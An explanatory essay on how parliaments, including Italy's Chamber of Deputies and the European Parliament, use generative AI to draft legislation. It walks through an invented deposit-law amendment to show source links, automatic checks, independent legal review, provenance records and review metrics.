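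The tool for members comes from GENAI4LEX-B, a project that Palmirani leads. According to Apolitical's case study *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation*, which discloses that AI helped write it, generative AI drafts and summarises text, while a separate engine, Houdini, uses rules that people have written in a formal language to flag clashes between a draft and existing law. Such an engine can list the rules behind each warning, so it comes close to meeting the demand for faithful explanation, but only for laws that someone has formalised. The team also wrote a short guide for members and staff on interpreting the output. Nobody has yet measured the tool's effect on legislation.

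DepuChat is a transparency tool for citizens that draws only on the Chamber's certified documents. The Chamber's specification for a similar chatbot, in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Chatbot for the parliamentary documentation website* (2024), requires links to the references behind each answer. Ascani acknowledged that a chatbot restricted to a closed set of documents can still invent answers. She added that a single error could compromise a tool meant to let voters hold members to account.

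Accountability for the tools' output depends on rules of conduct. In July 2026 a committee of the Chamber began examining draft guidelines for members, which it planned to adopt in September. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*, responsibility stays with whoever orders the use of AI, and members should disclose any use of AI that significantly affected material for publication and keep unfiled drafts out of public tools.

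The European Parliament also aims to keep drafts in-house, but by a different method. Its EPGenAI Hub gives members and staff official access to models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament was testing the Hub in July and could start the rollout in September. The Hub mainly addresses confidentiality. It also makes transparency easier, since an institution can log the use of its own platform, and having four suppliers is better than relying on one. But a general model on an official platform can still cite a repealed Act, so the Hub needs dated legal sources and citation checks before it can do much for explainability.

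### One amendment in eight steps

Software meets only some of the demands, so the procedure around it has to meet the rest. An invented amendment to the deposit bill shows how this could work. Clause 3 caps all deposits at two months' rent from 1 January 2028. On 1 March 2027, a member decides to seek a higher limit for furnished flats.

Before opening any tool, the member writes down the purpose, which is that landlords should have cover for damaged furniture but should not escape the cap by leaving a chair in the flat. The member also notes a preference for three months' rent, for later comparison.

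A researcher searches for the law in force on furnished flats. The search should use the date the bill takes effect, but the researcher leaves it set to today's date. The software returns section 12 of the tenancy Act, which sets a three-month limit, and section 2(4), which defines "furnished flat".

The model receives the purpose and these provisions and writes three alternative drafts. Draft A allows a deposit of three months' rent if the landlord gives the tenant a signed inventory. Draft B keeps the limit at two months' rent and adds a separate deposit for the furniture. Draft C keeps the two-month limit and lets the landlord require insurance. All three are based on the assumption that landlords need more protection, so the member also asks for the best case against any exemption.

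**Linked sources.** The screen shows the text of each cited provision next to the statement that relies on it. The researcher can check the statement against the words "furnished flat" in section 2(4).

**Automatic checks.** The software confirms that the amendment fits into clause 3 and that every cited provision will be in force on 1 January 2028. The figures also pass its test at a rent of 900, for which draft A allows a deposit of 2,700 with an inventory and 1,800 without one.

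**Independent legal review.** A lawyer who took no part in the drafting receives the purpose and draft A, but not the model's explanation. The lawyer runs a new search of the law as it will stand on 1 January 2028 and finds that section 2(4) will define "holiday let", because the law that takes effect in July 2027 moves "furnished flat" to section 2(5). As drafted, the amendment would have given the higher limit to holiday lets and left furnished flats at two months. The lawyer corrects the reference, and the software repeats its checks in case the correction contains a typing error.

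A procedure can require members to give reasons when they approve a draft. For example, a member who chooses draft A might write that draft B would make tenants pay two deposits and that draft C would depend on an insurance market that may not develop. A committee can question both reasons without knowing anything about the model.

**Publication.** The amendment appears with a record of how it came about.

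Two steps that seemed designed to catch the wrong reference missed it. The linked source was accurate for the date the researcher had chosen. The automatic check tested whether section 2(4) would exist in 2028, and it will. The office could add a rule that compares the text of each cited provision on the two dates and flags any difference. It should also make the bill's starting date the default for searches, which would do more good than reprimanding the researcher. The office would still need the lawyer to catch errors that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

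### What the record contains

A provenance record for this amendment might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Amendment 212 to clause 3, final version of 4 March 2027 |
| Purpose | Member's statement of 1 March, written before any use of AI |
| Law used | Tenancy Act, sections 2(5) and 12, as in force on 1 January 2028 |
| Use of AI | Name and version of the model, which wrote three drafts from the purpose and the sources |
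| Human changes | Reviewer replaced "section 2(4)" with "section 2(5)" because the first search used the wrong date |
| Automatic checks | Structure, existence and validity of references, sample calculations; all passed before and after the correction |
| Legal review | Name of the lawyer, who ran a separate search; 25 minutes |
| Decision | Member chose draft A on 4 March, with reasons |
| Withheld | Prompts and full text of drafts B and C, with a fingerprint of the sealed file |

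The record shows that the checks passed even though the reference was wrong. This is the most useful line for anyone who wants to improve the checks, though an office will be tempted to leave it out. The office should keep the record for as long as courts may have to interpret the amendment.

Akoma Ntoso can hold much of this information beside the text, with a source for each entry. Palmirani and colleagues call provenance fundamental to judging how authoritative an annotation is. The record lets another person repeat the search, read the same version of the law and see who decided what, but it does not prove that the model's stated reasons produced its output.

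### Five measures and how people could game them

A parliament can measure how well its tools and procedures meet the demands and track the figures over time, but each figure would give someone a reason to improve the number without improving the work.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for citations | Share of a random sample of citations whose text supports the statement | Cite only obvious points and leave doubtful ones without a source |
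| Detection of errors | Share of planted errors that reviewers find | Plant easy errors, or warn reviewers when a test is coming |
| Rejections | Share of AI suggestions that people reject, with the reason for each | Reject trivial wording to look independent, or choose the same reason from a menu every time |
| Time to check | Median minutes from opening a draft to approving it | Leave the draft open on the screen |
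| Reconstruction | Share of past texts for which an outsider can establish the sources, changes and decision from the record | Write the reasons afterwards, or bury them in thousands of log entries |

A parliament can defeat some of these tricks by also measuring the share of legal statements that have a supporting source. Suppose a briefing makes 20 statements about existing law and gives sound citations for ten of them. Its score for supported citations is 100%, but only 50% of its legal statements have a source that supports them. The second figure falls when a drafter leaves out awkward citations.

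Planted errors are harder to approve without proper checking if they come from real mistakes. The EU publishes corrigenda, official corrections to laws already in print. In *Hybrid AI Framework for Legal Analysis of the EU Legislation Corrigenda*, Palmirani, Sovrano and colleagues classified them to find ways of preventing errors during drafting. A parliament could take its planted errors from its own corrections and have someone outside the drafting office choose them.

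Checking time and rejection rates mean little without the detection rate, which is the share of planted errors that reviewers find. If checking time falls from 20 minutes to 8, better links to sources may have saved the time, or reviewers may have stopped reading. If reviewers still find 80% of planted errors in 8 minutes, the office has saved time without weakening the review, but if they find only 40%, the review is no longer an adequate safeguard. Managers who set a target for speed should therefore also set a minimum detection rate.

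To test whether drafting decisions can be reconstructed, a clerk could pick ten amendments at random each year and give an outsider an hour with the record of each. The outsider would have to identify which version of the law the drafter used and who chose between the drafts. This would show whether the record is usable, which can't be judged from the size of a log.

### What the safeguards cost

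Annotation takes the most work at the start. The LEOS researchers began with texts that the EU's Publications Office already held in a structured format, but still relied on regular patterns to recognise definitions, and found them in only 899 documents. They may have missed definitions in annexes or in unusual wording. A parliament with decades of scanned statutes would have much more to do, although Palmirani and colleagues point out that many already have digital collections to build on. Labels also contain mistakes. In the LEOS report's sample template, the machine-readable name for the Council is misspelled "EUCoucil", so a search for duties owed to the Council under the correct spelling would miss the clause. A parliament could start with the Acts that its members amend most often, and warn users which Acts are missing from the collection.

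Legal review causes most of the delay. At 25 minutes each, 2,000 amendments would take about 833 hours, or four weeks for five lawyers who did nothing else. If only 150 amendments changed who pays or relied on another Act, reviewing only those would take 62 hours. Somebody would have to identify those 150, and an amendment that looks technical can change who benefits. Any member should be able to request the full procedure for any amendment, including an opponent's.

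Confidentiality is harder to handle because good political drafting often requires secrecy. A discarded draft might be the member's fallback in a negotiation, and publishing it would reveal how far the member will go. The prompts and discarded drafts can instead be sealed in a file, with only a fingerprint published, which is a short code that software calculates from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so the member could open the file after the vote and show that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint cannot show that the file was honest or complete when it was sealed. Parliament would also need a rule on who may demand that a member open the file, and a simple majority should not have that power over the opposition.

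Dependence on suppliers can undo the other safeguards, because a supplier may update its model between the test and the vote, raise its prices or withdraw the product. Several officials whom Fitsilis and Mikros interviewed wanted the EU to invest in European open-source technology to keep control over data and systems. Open standards also help, because statutes and records in Akoma Ntoso remain readable when the model changes. But running the software in-house brings its own difficulties. Palmirani told Apolitical that her team had worked in small pieces to limit computing costs, that the system had crashed during tests, and that someone always had to monitor its performance.

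She also asked how the government and parliament can keep their roles apart if they use the same tool, which open-source code does not settle. The Bologna team plans to try its tools with the Commission's IT department as well as the Chamber. Sharing would save both institutions money, but an error in the shared rules could pass unnoticed through both the government's draft and parliament's review. Parliament would therefore need at least its own logs, its own tests and a lawyer who searches the statute book without the tool.
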